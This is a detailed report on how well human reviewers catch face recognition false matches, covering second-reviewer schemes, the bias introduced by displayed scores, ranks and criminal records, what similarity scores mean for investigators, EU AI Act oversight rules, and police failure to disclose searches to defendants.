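Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on pairs of strangers that face recognition algorithms had scored as similar. They ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 clear photographs of 2,087 people and found the thresholds at which each algorithm had a false match rate of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. Between each threshold and the next, they picked the algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs of strangers. They then showed each of 801 untrained volunteers one algorithm's nine pairs of strangers and three genuine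 pairs. The volunteers saw only the faces, with no label or score, so the results measure how well people spot these errors before automation bias has any effect.

| False match rate at which the pair would pass as a match | Strangers accepted by reviewers | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
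| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle percentage follows from the sensitivity and criterion beside it. As the algorithm's setting gets stricter, the strangers it still matches look more alike, and reviewers accept a larger share of them. Sensitivity fell here, unlike in the experiments with labels, because the faces were harder to tell apart.

Edakoth and colleagues call this an unintended consequence of strict settings, but strict settings still protect innocent people far better than lenient ones. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between strangers. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them pass 85. At one in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% pass about two. Most of the protection at the strict setting comes from the algorithm. Reviewers there catch about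 eight false matches in ten, fewer than the nine in ten an owner might expect from their performance at the lenient setting.

The volunteers were also bad at confirming true matches, accepting only 67% of them, although every algorithm had scored these pairs higher than any pair of strangers. The design may explain part of this, since nine pairs in every twelve showed strangers, and people who see mostly strangers may start to expect them.

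Reviewers also did much better with some algorithms than with others. The sensitivity and criterion for each algorithm imply that, in the strictest range, volunteers accepted about 17% of the pairs of strangers from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst. The four algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual measures, so Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should also compare how easily people catch an algorithm's errors. That is sensible, but this experiment can't yet rank products. It used only three pairs of strangers from each algorithm in that range, so one unusually good pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. About 200 people judged each set of three, so the percentages are precise for those pairs, but we can't infer much from them about the thousands of others that the same algorithm would confuse.

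Reviewing matches is harder outside the laboratory because police images are worse than these photographs and a gallery of 19 million contains closer lookalikes than a set of 2,087 people. Reviewers also normally see the system's answer. If a "same" label moved the criterion as much as it did for Howard's volunteers (0.11 from the control group), acceptance in the strictest range would rise from 21% to about 25%. This rough estimate is probably low for a system that a reviewer has learned to trust, since the labels in Howard's experiment were wrong half the time.

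The results also give some support to human review as a protection for people the system has wrongly matched. Untrained people with no special instructions, who didn't know what the algorithm had decided, rejected about four in five of the hardest false matches, which is much better than having no check.

### Whether trained reviewers do better

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a paid volunteer. A police force can fairly object that its own reviewers are trained, and this objection is right about a small group of specialists but weaker for the many people whose job includes checking matches.

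The passport officers in White's study had been in their jobs for eight years on average and had received a little training when they started. They did no better than students, and their accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Officers check about 60 lists a day but rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little to learn from.

The examiners' advantage of about 20 points came from choosing the wrong face less often. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else. If that holds for police work, a trained examiner mainly protects innocent people, which is what critics of these searches want most. But there were only seven examiners, and nobody knows how much of their skill came from training. They may have been better at comparing faces to begin with and stayed in the job because of it.

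White's participants saw the faces returned by a search in shuffled order, with no ranking or verdict. Ng tested whether professionals resist a wrong verdict. She compared 28 professionals, 17 of them facial examiners, with 28 other people of the same age and sex. Each participant judged 40 pairs of faces alone, then saw a "same" or "different" label from what they believed was an AI system of unknown reliability, and judged again. Half of the labels were wrong.

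| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% |

The professionals were clearly more accurate than the novices when the label was right, but the difference was not statistically significant when it was wrong. They had rated the labels as less trustworthy than the novices did, yet their accuracy differed more between right and wrong labels (24 points, against 19 for the novices). Those gaps overstate the harm from wrong labels because they include the help from right ones. With 28 people in each group, the experiment is too small to establish that professionals are as easily misled as novices. Still, the professionals' qualifications and scepticism were not enough to make them ignore wrong labels.

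Howard and colleagues thought that examiners might do better than this in forensic work, where they can spend weeks or months on a single comparison and may learn how an algorithm tends to fail. White and colleagues also cite evidence that examiners' advantage over other people is clearest when they have longer to look. Ng's participants could take their time over each pair, but a short online test is very different from a forensic examination.

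Many people who check matches in practice are not examiners. At Rite Aid they were shop staff, and immigration agents use Mobile Fortify in the street. British operators who search the Police National Database are trained, but most of those the Home Office surveyed could not recall any recent training. Results from students and volunteers are probably a better guide to these reviewers than results from examiners.

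Passport staff in White's study scored from 20% to 85%, and these differences tend to persist from one test to the next. White and colleagues therefore recommended choosing reviewers by testing them on the kind of list they will see at work, which an employer can do without waiting for better training. They also suggested adding known matches to the daily queue to measure how many staff find. An employer could do the same with known false matches, picking them from its own algorithm's mistakes, as Edakoth and colleagues did. Staff would then see errors often enough to expect them, and the employer would learn what share of its false matches reviewers accept.

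## Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer accepts about a fifth of the hardest false matches, an obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. Police forces often cite this check, and EU law will soon require it for some systems. How much it helps depends mostly on what the second reviewer knows beforehand and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

### Forms of second review

In a blind second review, another person receives only the two photographs and records an answer before learning what the first reviewer or the software decided. This can catch slips caused by hurry or tiredness and mistakes peculiar to one person, but not a resemblance that fools nearly everybody or an error made before the comparison, such as attaching the wrong video to the case. If the office sends only accepted matches to the second reviewer, that person can tell that the first reviewer said "same", so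 the office has to mix in pairs that the first reviewer rejected.

In an informed review, the second person sees the first answer, and perhaps the reasons for it. That person may notice a weak argument or an obvious difference between the faces, but does not start out neutral. Howard and colleagues found that people need less resemblance to say "same" after seeing another person's answer, and that a computer's answer has an equally large effect. British police use informed review for searches of the Police National Database.

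Two reviewers can also examine a match together and discuss it. One may point out a scar that the other missed, but they give a single answer, which may be the more confident reviewer's, and any disagreement goes unrecorded.

A supervisor's sign-off mainly checks procedure. The supervisor can see that the image was too poor to use or that somebody skipped a step, but won't catch a wrong match without comparing the faces.

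Finally, an office can have each person separately rate the pair on a scale from "sure they are different" to "sure they are the same", and treat an average above a set point as a match. Unlike a yes or no, the scale records doubt. But one person's confident mistake can outweigh a colleague's mild doubt, whereas requiring both to say "same" would have stopped the match.

### How many false matches get past two people

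Suppose a match goes forward only if two reviewers accept it, and each accepts 21% of false matches, as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did with the closest lookalikes. If the reviewers' errors are independent, 4.4% of false matches (0.21 × 0.21) get past both, so the second reviewer catches 79% of the errors that the first one missed.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because both people are looking at the same two faces. Suppose 20% of false matches are such close lookalikes that 80% of reviewers accept them, while only 6.25% of reviewers accept each of the others. One reviewer still accepts 21% overall:

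0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.21

but two reviewers both accept

0.2 × 0.80² + 0.8 × 0.0625² = 0.131

or about 13%. The table shows how many of 1,000 false matches would get through if every reviewer had to accept them.

| Reviewers who must agree | Errors independent | Errors clustered on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 210 | 210 |
| Two | 44 | 131 |
| Three | 9 | 103 |

In the clustered case, the second reviewer catches most of the ordinary mistakes. Almost all the remaining mistakes involve lookalikes, so a third reviewer adds little.

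The same thing happens with any uneven set of faces. If p is the share of reviewers who accept a particular false match, two reviewers drawn from the same pool both accept it with probability p². Averaged over all false matches, that gives

P(both accept) = (mean of p)² + (variance of p)

The variance can't be negative, so 4.4% is the best case, and any unevenness makes the result worse. The 20% and 80% in the example are invented. To find the real figures, an employer would have to show all its reviewers the same known false matches and count how many reviewers accept each one.

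Shared errors probably have causes other than lookalikes. *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test* (O'Toole, 2020) reports that both experts and algorithms do worse with faces of another race, changes of viewpoint and disguises. Two reviewers of the same ethnicity may therefore have trouble with the same faces.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. If knowing it shifted the criterion by as much as a "same" label did in Howard's experiment, the share that both accept would rise only from 13.1% to about 13.7%. If the second reviewer copied the first, it would be 21%. A respected colleague or a superior officer probably influences a reviewer more than a label influenced volunteers in a short test, so the benefit of blinding lies somewhere between those two cases. The calculation also assumes that reviewers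 look just as carefully when they know somebody else will check, which may not be true.

Requiring both reviewers to agree also rejects some correct matches. Edakoth's volunteers accepted only 67% of genuine pairs, so two independent reviewers would both accept about 45%. A shop that wants to avoid confronting innocent customers can accept that. In a murder inquiry, it would be better to send disagreements to a third examiner than to drop the lead.

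### What pairs and groups have achieved in tests

Nearly all the evidence on second review comes from laboratory or online tests, and most of it concerns averaging reviewers' ratings rather than requiring both reviewers to agree.

Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students a version of the task that White and colleagues set passport officers, with 80 applicants and lists of four faces instead of eight. Students working alone wrongly reported a match on 20.8% of the lists that didn't include the applicant. The researchers combined the students' ratings on a computer, without the students meeting. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always rating genuine matches above false ones. Averaging three people's ratings raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.941, and the gains levelled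 off at about eight people.

Choosing better reviewers is an alternative to adding more. In the same study, students who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on screening tests a week earlier wrongly reported a match on only 13.1% of those lists and found slightly more of the applicants (78.1%, against 74.5% for everyone). One of these students therefore did about as well at rejecting strangers as the two ordinary reviewers in the clustered example. Selection also works in combination with averaging, which gave an AUC of 0.963 for three of the better students.

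Professional examiners and super-recognisers, people with a natural gift for faces, are good candidates for the second reviewer. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the passport-list test, against 69% for examiners. That gap could easily be chance, but the two groups may suit different kinds of second review. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. If reviewers' ratings are averaged, someone who is always certain has more influence on the result than someone who expresses doubt.

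Averaging ratings may also protect innocent people less than its overall accuracy suggests. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one sitting, then combined the ratings in different ways.

| Whose ratings | Different-person pairs right | Same-person pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| One person, first attempt | 78.7% | 85.0% |
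| The same person, two attempts averaged | 77.6% | 88.1% |
| Two people averaged | 80.0% | 89.9% |
| Three people averaged | 81.7% | 95.2% |

Averaging two people's ratings cut the share of strangers accepted only from 21.3% to 20.0%, and most of the gain was in recognising genuine matches. This was partly because participants became readier to say "same" as the session went on, and the averages included ratings from later rounds. When another 83 people did the three rounds a week apart, that drift was smaller, and averaging two people's ratings cut the share from 22.7% to 18.5%. Both versions of the two-reviewer calculation still give a much larger fall when both reviewers must agree.

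The table also shows that a shop can't replace a second reviewer by asking its only guard to look twice. People gave inconsistent answers to 36% of the different-person pairs over the three rounds, but averaging each person's answers made them no better at rejecting strangers.

Ratings by two different people had a correlation of about 0.54. That figure is wrong for the two-reviewer calculation because it includes the pairs that both people got right. Nobody seems to have published how often two reviewers accept the same false match from a modern algorithm, which is the figure an employer needs.

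Having two reviewers answer separately is a better choice for an owner than having them discuss each match, since it is no less accurate and shows where they disagreed. In an experiment by Jeckeln and colleagues that O'Toole summarises, pairs who discussed each decision were more accurate than individuals, but no more accurate than pairs whose separate ratings the researchers averaged. The more accurate partner's decision predicted the pair's joint decision, so the discussion seems mostly to have helped the weaker partner. An earlier experiment by Dowsett and Burton, which *Let's talk about faces* cites, found that working in pairs improved only people who had done badly on an initial test.

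### Using an algorithm as the second judge

The best-known study of professionals is Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Its 184 participants, made up of 57 facial examiners, 30 reviewers, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students, rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. Examiners write reports for court, while reviewers make quicker decisions, such as on visa applications, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). The study also tested four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs.

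The face specialists beat the fingerprint examiners and the students, though individuals varied widely. Averaging several examiners' judgments made the results much more accurate and raised the weakest scores. The researchers were surprised that averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's worked better than averaging two examiners' judgments. They attributed this to differences in how people and algorithms compare faces, though they couldn't say what those differences were.

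In October 2025, some of the same team examined when averaging helps. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2018 answers and those of 73 people who had judged 84 other pairs. They found that the average of two judges' answers usually beat the better judge's answers only if the two were about equally good. The benefit shrank as the gap between them widened, and when the gap was large, the average was worse than the better judge alone.

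Under the rule, adding a person can improve accuracy even if that person is less accurate than the algorithm. In the test of 84 pairs, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.947, and adding a person whose AUC was up to 0.092 lower could improve on it. In the 2018 test, the person's AUC could be up to 0.188 lower. The table gives average AUCs for the 2018 test.

| Who judges | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.796 |
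| Two people paired at random | 0.874 |
| The algorithm averaged with every person in turn | 0.944 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.958 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.961 |
| The algorithm, averaged only with people within the limit | 0.975 |

Two people together did much better than one person alone. But averaging the algorithm with every reviewer gave a lower average score than the algorithm alone, because of the weakest reviewers. An owner who wants the gain in the last row has to test reviewers first and leave some out. Even then the gain would probably be smaller, since the researchers used the same answers to set the cutoff and to measure the result. The results for the best pairs have the same problem.

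These results don't transfer easily to a police search or a shop alert. The researchers chose the test pairs, whereas in a search a stranger reaches the reviewer because the algorithm has already given the face a high score. Averaging in the same algorithm's score would count its mistake again. A second algorithm from another developer might help more, and Carragher and Hancock cite evidence that combining different algorithms improves accuracy. However, two algorithms can confuse the same lookalikes. People in both tests rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, so the results are weak evidence of how a reviewer would judge a face after receiving an alert.

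The algorithms in these tests are also old. The gap between people and software has grown since 2017, and by the researchers' rule, the wider the gap, the fewer people can improve on the software by averaging. People may still be useful on the pairs a modern algorithm gets wrong, but neither test was designed to measure this.

### Rules that require a second person

The strongest legal rule is Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. This can include live cameras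 in a shop, but not a phone that checks its owner's face.

"Separately" implies two checks, but the article doesn't require either person to be unaware of the other's answer. Under Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, one of the two people may be the system's operator, both may work for the same organisation, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. On that reading, a guard who receives an alert and a colleague who glances at the same screen and clicks "confirm" could probably satisfy the duty.

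The article also has a large exception. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation, need not follow the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A shop chain that installs cameras before December 2027 and does not significantly change the system's design could therefore avoid the rule indefinitely.

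Forensic examiners have their own guidelines, which are advisory. They come mainly from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an expert body that supports the development of US forensic standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. In 2023, FISWG asked for comments on a draft guideline for applying ACE-V to one-to-one face comparisons, as Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers* reported. Fingerprint examiners have long used ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the verification step, a second examiner repeats the whole examination without assuming that the first was right, according to CBDIAI's *Verification phase of ACE-V*, which describes fingerprint practice. The same page presents the step as an attempt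 to disprove an identification, so the check is not blind, because the verifier knows that a colleague has made one.

Danish analysts follow FISWG's guidelines for feature analysis. They use a double-blind procedure, and a full comparison takes half a day, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. That is practical in a forensic laboratory but not for an officer whose suspect is walking past a camera.

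Police practice varies. IDEMIA (2025), which sells face recognition to police, describes a best practice in which one examiner goes through the candidate list, two more experts review the result blind, and investigators hear of a match only if all three agree. Detroit's police adopted a rule that a second examiner must corroborate a lead. South Wales Police had a similar rule for live alerts. The US Department of Justice and Department of Homeland Security recommend that state and local police review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one, a review that one person can do.

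### No measurement in the field

No published field study appears to have measured how many false matches a mandatory second review catches in practice. The 2018 study came closest in one respect, because examiners could work in their own laboratories with their usual tools, but they judged test pairs rather than real cases. NIST, which took part in the study, said at the time that forensic casework did not combine examiners with algorithms and that the study had not tested the combination in casework. IDEMIA and the Danish analysts describe procedures but do not report error rates.

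Regulators may not ask for such a measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and tests of real reviewers, which take far more resources. For Article 14(5), a checklist could be as simple as confirming that the log contains two names.

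An owner that already tests individual reviewers by adding known false matches to the daily queue could test pairs the same way. It would hide each reviewer's answer from the other and count how many false matches both accept. Letting the second reviewer see the first answer for part of the queue would show how much blinding helps. The owner would need a good number of false matches from each demographic group, because two reviewers may protect some groups better than others. The rate at which reviewers agree is easier to collect, but it can't replace this test because it would also be high if the second reviewer copied the first.

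## Who should see the match score

Hiding one reviewer's answer from another does little good if both have already seen the software's result. Many systems show it beside each candidate as a score or rank, often with the candidate's criminal record. Some of this information then goes to the investigator, and occasionally to the accused. The reviewer has to compare two faces without relying on the score. The investigator has to know how strong a match is as evidence, and a defendant has to be able to find out how the police came to suspect them.

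### A score or a bare verdict

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested two ways of showing reviewers a face recognition algorithm's result. Their participants, all Londoners, judged 160 pairs of men's faces chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different people, and the researchers told participants to expect about one such pair in ten. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the algorithm's result and rated the pair again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score and knew the match threshold. A second group of 56 saw only whether the algorithm had classified the pair as a match.

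People got better at telling faces apart by about the same amount whether they saw the algorithm's score or only its verdict. Those who saw only the verdict, however, were more likely to say "same", and so accepted more pairs of different people. People who saw the score changed their answers a good deal when it was far from the threshold and much less when it was close. People who saw only the verdict changed their answers by about the same amount on every pair, which left them overconfident about the pairs that scored closest to the threshold.

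This is decent evidence for showing a score if the reviewer is going to see any computer output. However, the two groups were recruited in the same way for consecutive experiments, rather than randomly assigned. Another 111 people judged the pairs with no computer output and were about as lenient as the group shown verdicts, so the scores may have made people more careful, rather than the verdicts making them less careful.

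The algorithm was also real and got all 160 pairs right, and the researchers told participants it was over 99.9% accurate. The experiment therefore shows how people use correct advice. Ng tested scores shown beside wrong labels and found that they neither changed people's decisions nor helped them trust the system less when it was wrong. Mueller and colleagues note that Carragher and Hancock found no benefit from adding a score to a verdict, though people in that experiment could answer only "same" or "different".

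The scores may also have been easier to read than those in most products. The algorithm's raw scores ran from −0.1 to 1, with a match threshold of 0.3, and the researchers rescaled them to put the threshold at 0.5. A raw score of 0.35 became about 0.54. Without that change, a reviewer might have read 0.35 as a poor match, even though the algorithm had called it a match. Mueller and colleagues only assumed that the new scale was clearer, and suggested testing this. An owner who displays a vendor's raw scores can't count on the same result.

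### Random scores and criminal records

A score can also mislead. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 Americans to act as examiners in two searches. Each search had a probe image from a real criminal investigation and three candidates, all lookalikes the researchers had found online. The candidates were presumably innocent, so picking any of them was a mistake.

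In one search, the candidates had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they had randomly assigned backgrounds. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The last column gives the share of choices among people who picked a candidate.

| What the screen showed | Similarity to the probe (1 to 7) | Share of choices |
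|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they chose. The criminal record had a large effect on whom they chose and a smaller one on similarity ratings. People rated the man with convictions as more like the probe than the man from the Coast Guard, but the overall difference among the three men narrowly missed statistical significance. A quarter of those who chose somebody picked the man who had been in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed he had been in prison but missed the dates.

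These results don't prove that scores are harmless. Only 110 people picked somebody in the search with scores, so the true share of picks for the top-scoring face could be from about 26% to 44%. Even the lowest score, 84, may have seemed to indicate a good match. The comparison between scores and records is also uncertain, because the search with scores showed white men and the search with records showed Black men, while 69% of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and harder judgements are easier to bias. Still, the result for records should worry the police, since a record has no bearing on whether two faces match, and everyone in a gallery of arrest photographs has been arrested.

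The two experiments made different comparisons, which may be why they seem to disagree about scores. Mueller and colleagues compared a real score with a real verdict. Stewart and Kukucka compared high and low scores that were both meaningless and showed no verdict, so any effect could only be bias. A reviewer who will see the algorithm's answer is better off with a score than a verdict, because the score gives some idea of when the algorithm was close to undecided. But the score also affects how the faces look, which is a reason to look at the faces first.

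### The order of the list

A reviewer who can't see the scores can still see which candidate is ranked first. The best evidence on this comes from fingerprints, where examiners also work through a list ranked by a computer. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, sent 160 fingerprint marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 possible prints, to 23 working examiners who thought they were doing ordinary casework. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in total. Some lists did not contain the right print, and in the others the researchers put it at or near the top or bottom.

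Examiners spent longest on the matching print when it was at the top of the list. Overall, they missed it 26% to 31% of the time, depending on its position, but when they compared quickly, they were more likely to miss it lower down. They also wrongly identified 49 prints, mostly the first or second on the list. The researchers thought many of these were clicking errors, because the examiner had marked two or more prints on the same list as matches. The 12 errors that remained without those were also near the top.

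Resemblance explains part of that pattern, because the software had already put the most similar wrong prints first. Dror and Wertheim replied that some of the errors happened when the right print was further down the same list. That supports an effect of position, but there were only a handful of these errors, and in the 20-print lists none remain once the likely clicking errors are removed.

In later experiments they also altered the scores, which affected examiners less than rank did. In one experiment they assigned ranks and scores to prints at random, and examiners missed more of the true matches, but this did not happen in a further experiment. The examiners believed the ranking was real, so a high place misled them and a low place put them off. Examiners who knew the list was shuffled would not be misled in this way, but they would lose a useful clue, since the right print usually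 does come first. Dror and Wertheim therefore thought it premature to recommend shuffling until someone had found out whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

There is even less evidence on the effect of order for faces. Stewart and Kukucka always put the highest score first, so their experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the score. With three faces on a page, position may hardly matter.

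### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

Stewart and Kukucka propose two ways of protecting reviewers. The stricter is never to show them scores, ranks or background at all. The other is to hide these until the reviewer has recorded a decision. With their other suggestions added, the second version goes like this:

1. The software removes names, criminal records, scores and ranks from the candidate list and shuffles the faces.
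2. It adds a few people who cannot be the person sought, such as people who had died before the crime.
3. The reviewer, reminded that the right person may not be on the list, compares the candidates with the probe one at a time and records an answer for each.
4. The software then reveals the scores. The reviewer may change an answer, but the file keeps the original answer and the change.
5. Somebody who knows none of this compares the faces again.

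Fingerprint offices already use parts of this. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe how the Dutch national police try to limit bias, and recommend filtering out irrelevant facts, such as a suspect's history or alibi, before a search begins. They also warn about remarks colleagues make when handing over a case, for example that it is an easy identification or that the investigating officer needs a name quickly. Such remarks can also bias a face search, and software can't filter them out of a conversation.

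Hiding the criminal record has the most direct support, because the experiment with faces found that the record had a large effect on whom people chose, and a reviewer loses nothing by not knowing it. The evidence for hiding verdicts is also good, since reviewers in the labelling experiments followed them even after being told to ignore them. The evidence for shuffling comes only from fingerprint research. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on face searches.

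Some evidence suggests that judging first protects less than it seems to. Everyone in Mueller's experiment answered before seeing the output, but the group shown verdicts without scores still became more likely to say "same" in their unaided answers as the session went on. The output was "match" nine times in ten, and this influenced their answer on the next pair. The shift was slower in the group shown scores. An owner could avoid some of it by revealing scores at the end of a batch instead of after every case, though this too is untested.

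Recording a reviewer's first answer does not stop them from giving way to the score, but it does let a supervisor see when that happens. In the study by Hua and colleagues, participants also answered first, and many still gave way to wrong verdicts. An owner who cares most about innocent people could go further and let reviewers who have seen the score change "same" to "different", but require them to send the pair to a colleague if they want to change "different" to "same". This would lose some true matches, and how many depends on how often reviewers wrongly reject the right person.

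The known-innocent faces keep reviewers alert and also make it possible to estimate how often reviewers pick the wrong person. Suppose a search returns 40 candidates and the software adds 10 people who cannot be guilty, chosen to look as much like the probe as the candidates do. If the right person isn't on the list, a reviewer who mistakenly picks someone will pick one of those 10 about one time in five. So if reviewers pick a known-innocent face on 2 lists in 100, they are probably picking an innocent stranger from the search on about 8 more, and in ordinary casework nobody would learn of those errors. The estimate is too low if the added faces look less like the probe than the real candidates do, so they should come from the same gallery and the same search.

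Long lists are a practical problem because few examiners will give the 200th face the same care as the first. An office could keep the 20 or 50 best-scoring faces and shuffle them, so that the scores determine which faces are on the list but not their order.

Live cameras are a harder case, because an alert already signals a match and the officer may have only seconds to act on it. The score can only supplement the alert. Mueller's results suggest that the score helps if it shows how far the match is above the threshold, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct match, as the false alert on a missing child in Essex showed.

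### Why an 85% match is not an 85% chance

Investigators usually get the result after the reviewer has finished, and it may include a similarity score. "85% match" sounds like an 85% chance that the police have the right person, but the score is not a probability.

The figures in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a candidate scores between 0.80 and 0.85, which a screen might display as an 84% match. When the person sought was in the gallery, the right face scored in that range in 1.6% of searches, because 99.0% scored at least 0.80 and 97.4% at least 0.85. When the person was not in the gallery, the best-scoring stranger fell in that range in 2.5% of searches. The chance that the candidate is the right person is then

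πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of searches in which the person sought is in the gallery, s is the 1.6% and f is the 2.5%. If half of the people sought are in the gallery, the "84% match" is right 39% of the time. If one in ten is, it is right 7% of the time. The false matches also differ by group, so the same score means different things for different people.

| Person sought | Half of those sought are in the gallery | One in ten is in the gallery |
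|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the test | 39% | 7% |
| White people | 98% | 82% |
| Black people | 25% | 4% |
| Black women | 16% | 2% |

These illustrative figures use one value of s for every group, and the row for white people rests on a single false match. The figures are low mainly because the test photographs were so clear that the right person nearly always scored above 0.85, so a score just below that suggests a wrong match. With blurred stills, many more true matches would fall in the range. If 20% of them did, and strangers scored as before, the candidate would be right 89% of the time when half of the people sought are in the gallery. A larger gallery would lower the figure again, but the investigator would see "84%" in every case.

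Replacing the score with a word can be just as bad. In a New Jersey murder case, a Jersey City officer reported that a search had produced "a positive match" for a man named Tybear Miles. The prosecution later handed over the results of two searches. In one, photographs of Miles filled the first five places on a list of ten. In the other, he ranked eighth, behind photographs of other people whom the officer's report did not mention.

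A few plain facts would help an investigator more than the match score: how many candidates the search returned, what the reviewer concluded and how firmly, whether the image was good enough, and that the person sought may not be in the gallery. The score and its scale belong in the file, where another expert can examine them. This is a judgement based on the arithmetic, because nobody appears to have tested which wording investigators understand correctly.

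### How seldom defendants hear of a search

The file matters most to the accused, who has the strongest reason to look for a mistake in it. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The Post's reporters asked more than 100 US police departments for records, received arrest reports from 30, and gathered records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states over four years.

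Some police reports left out the role of face recognition in finding a suspect. Officers in Evansville, Indiana, wrote that they had recognised a man by his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photographs. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, credited "investigative databases". Internal records show that face recognition had helped in both cases. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every face recognition search result.

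The closest figure to a disclosure rate comes from Miami. Its police ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, and only 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned of the software. The true share may be higher, since the reporters couldn't reach everyone. The police also said that some searches had purposes other than identification, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts. The whole sample is also lopsided, because most departments refused to supply arrest records, and nobody knows whether those departments disclose more or less than the ones that did.

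*Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, requires prosecutors in the United States to give the defence evidence that could help it, but they can't disclose evidence they haven't seen. Katherine Fernandez Rundle, the state attorney in Miami, said the police had not told her office about face recognition in the vast majority of cases. After the reporters contacted them, the police and prosecutors promised to disclose its use in future, but her office would not commit to reviewing the 186 old cases.

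Police who don't disclose searches argue that a match is only a lead, but that lead decides whom they investigate next. Captain Nicholas Picerno, of the police in Montgomery, Maryland, said that his force doesn't treat a match as forensic science or make arrests on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. The police have a point, because they don't list every tip or database that pointed them towards a suspect, and the evidence at trial may be quite separate. But if the software picked the wrong person, a defendant who doesn't know about the search can't ask who else was on the list, or whether a later witness was only confirming what the police already believed.

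In an assault case in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, the list of results from Clearview AI, a company that searches pictures scraped from the web, included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. Clearview pointed out that the first two results showed the attacker, who later pleaded guilty. Both facts are useful to a court. But the company's contracts with several police departments bar the use of its results as evidence in court, which gives officers another reason to leave them out.

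### The New Jersey rulings

The leading case began with an armed robbery of a mobile phone shop in New Jersey in 2019. Police sent footage of the robber to the New York Police Department, whose search produced the mugshot of Francisco Arteaga. He said he had never been to New Jersey. His lawyers asked for thirteen items, and a judge refused the request in May 2022. An appeal court reversed that decision in June 2023, in an opinion by Judge Mawla (2023).

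The thirteen items are a good list of what a defence expert would need. They include the name and version of the software, its source code, its error rates and its results in NIST's tests. The defence also asked for the original probe image and every edited copy, the candidate list with ranks and scores, the system's scoring scale, details of the gallery, and the analyst's notes and qualifications.

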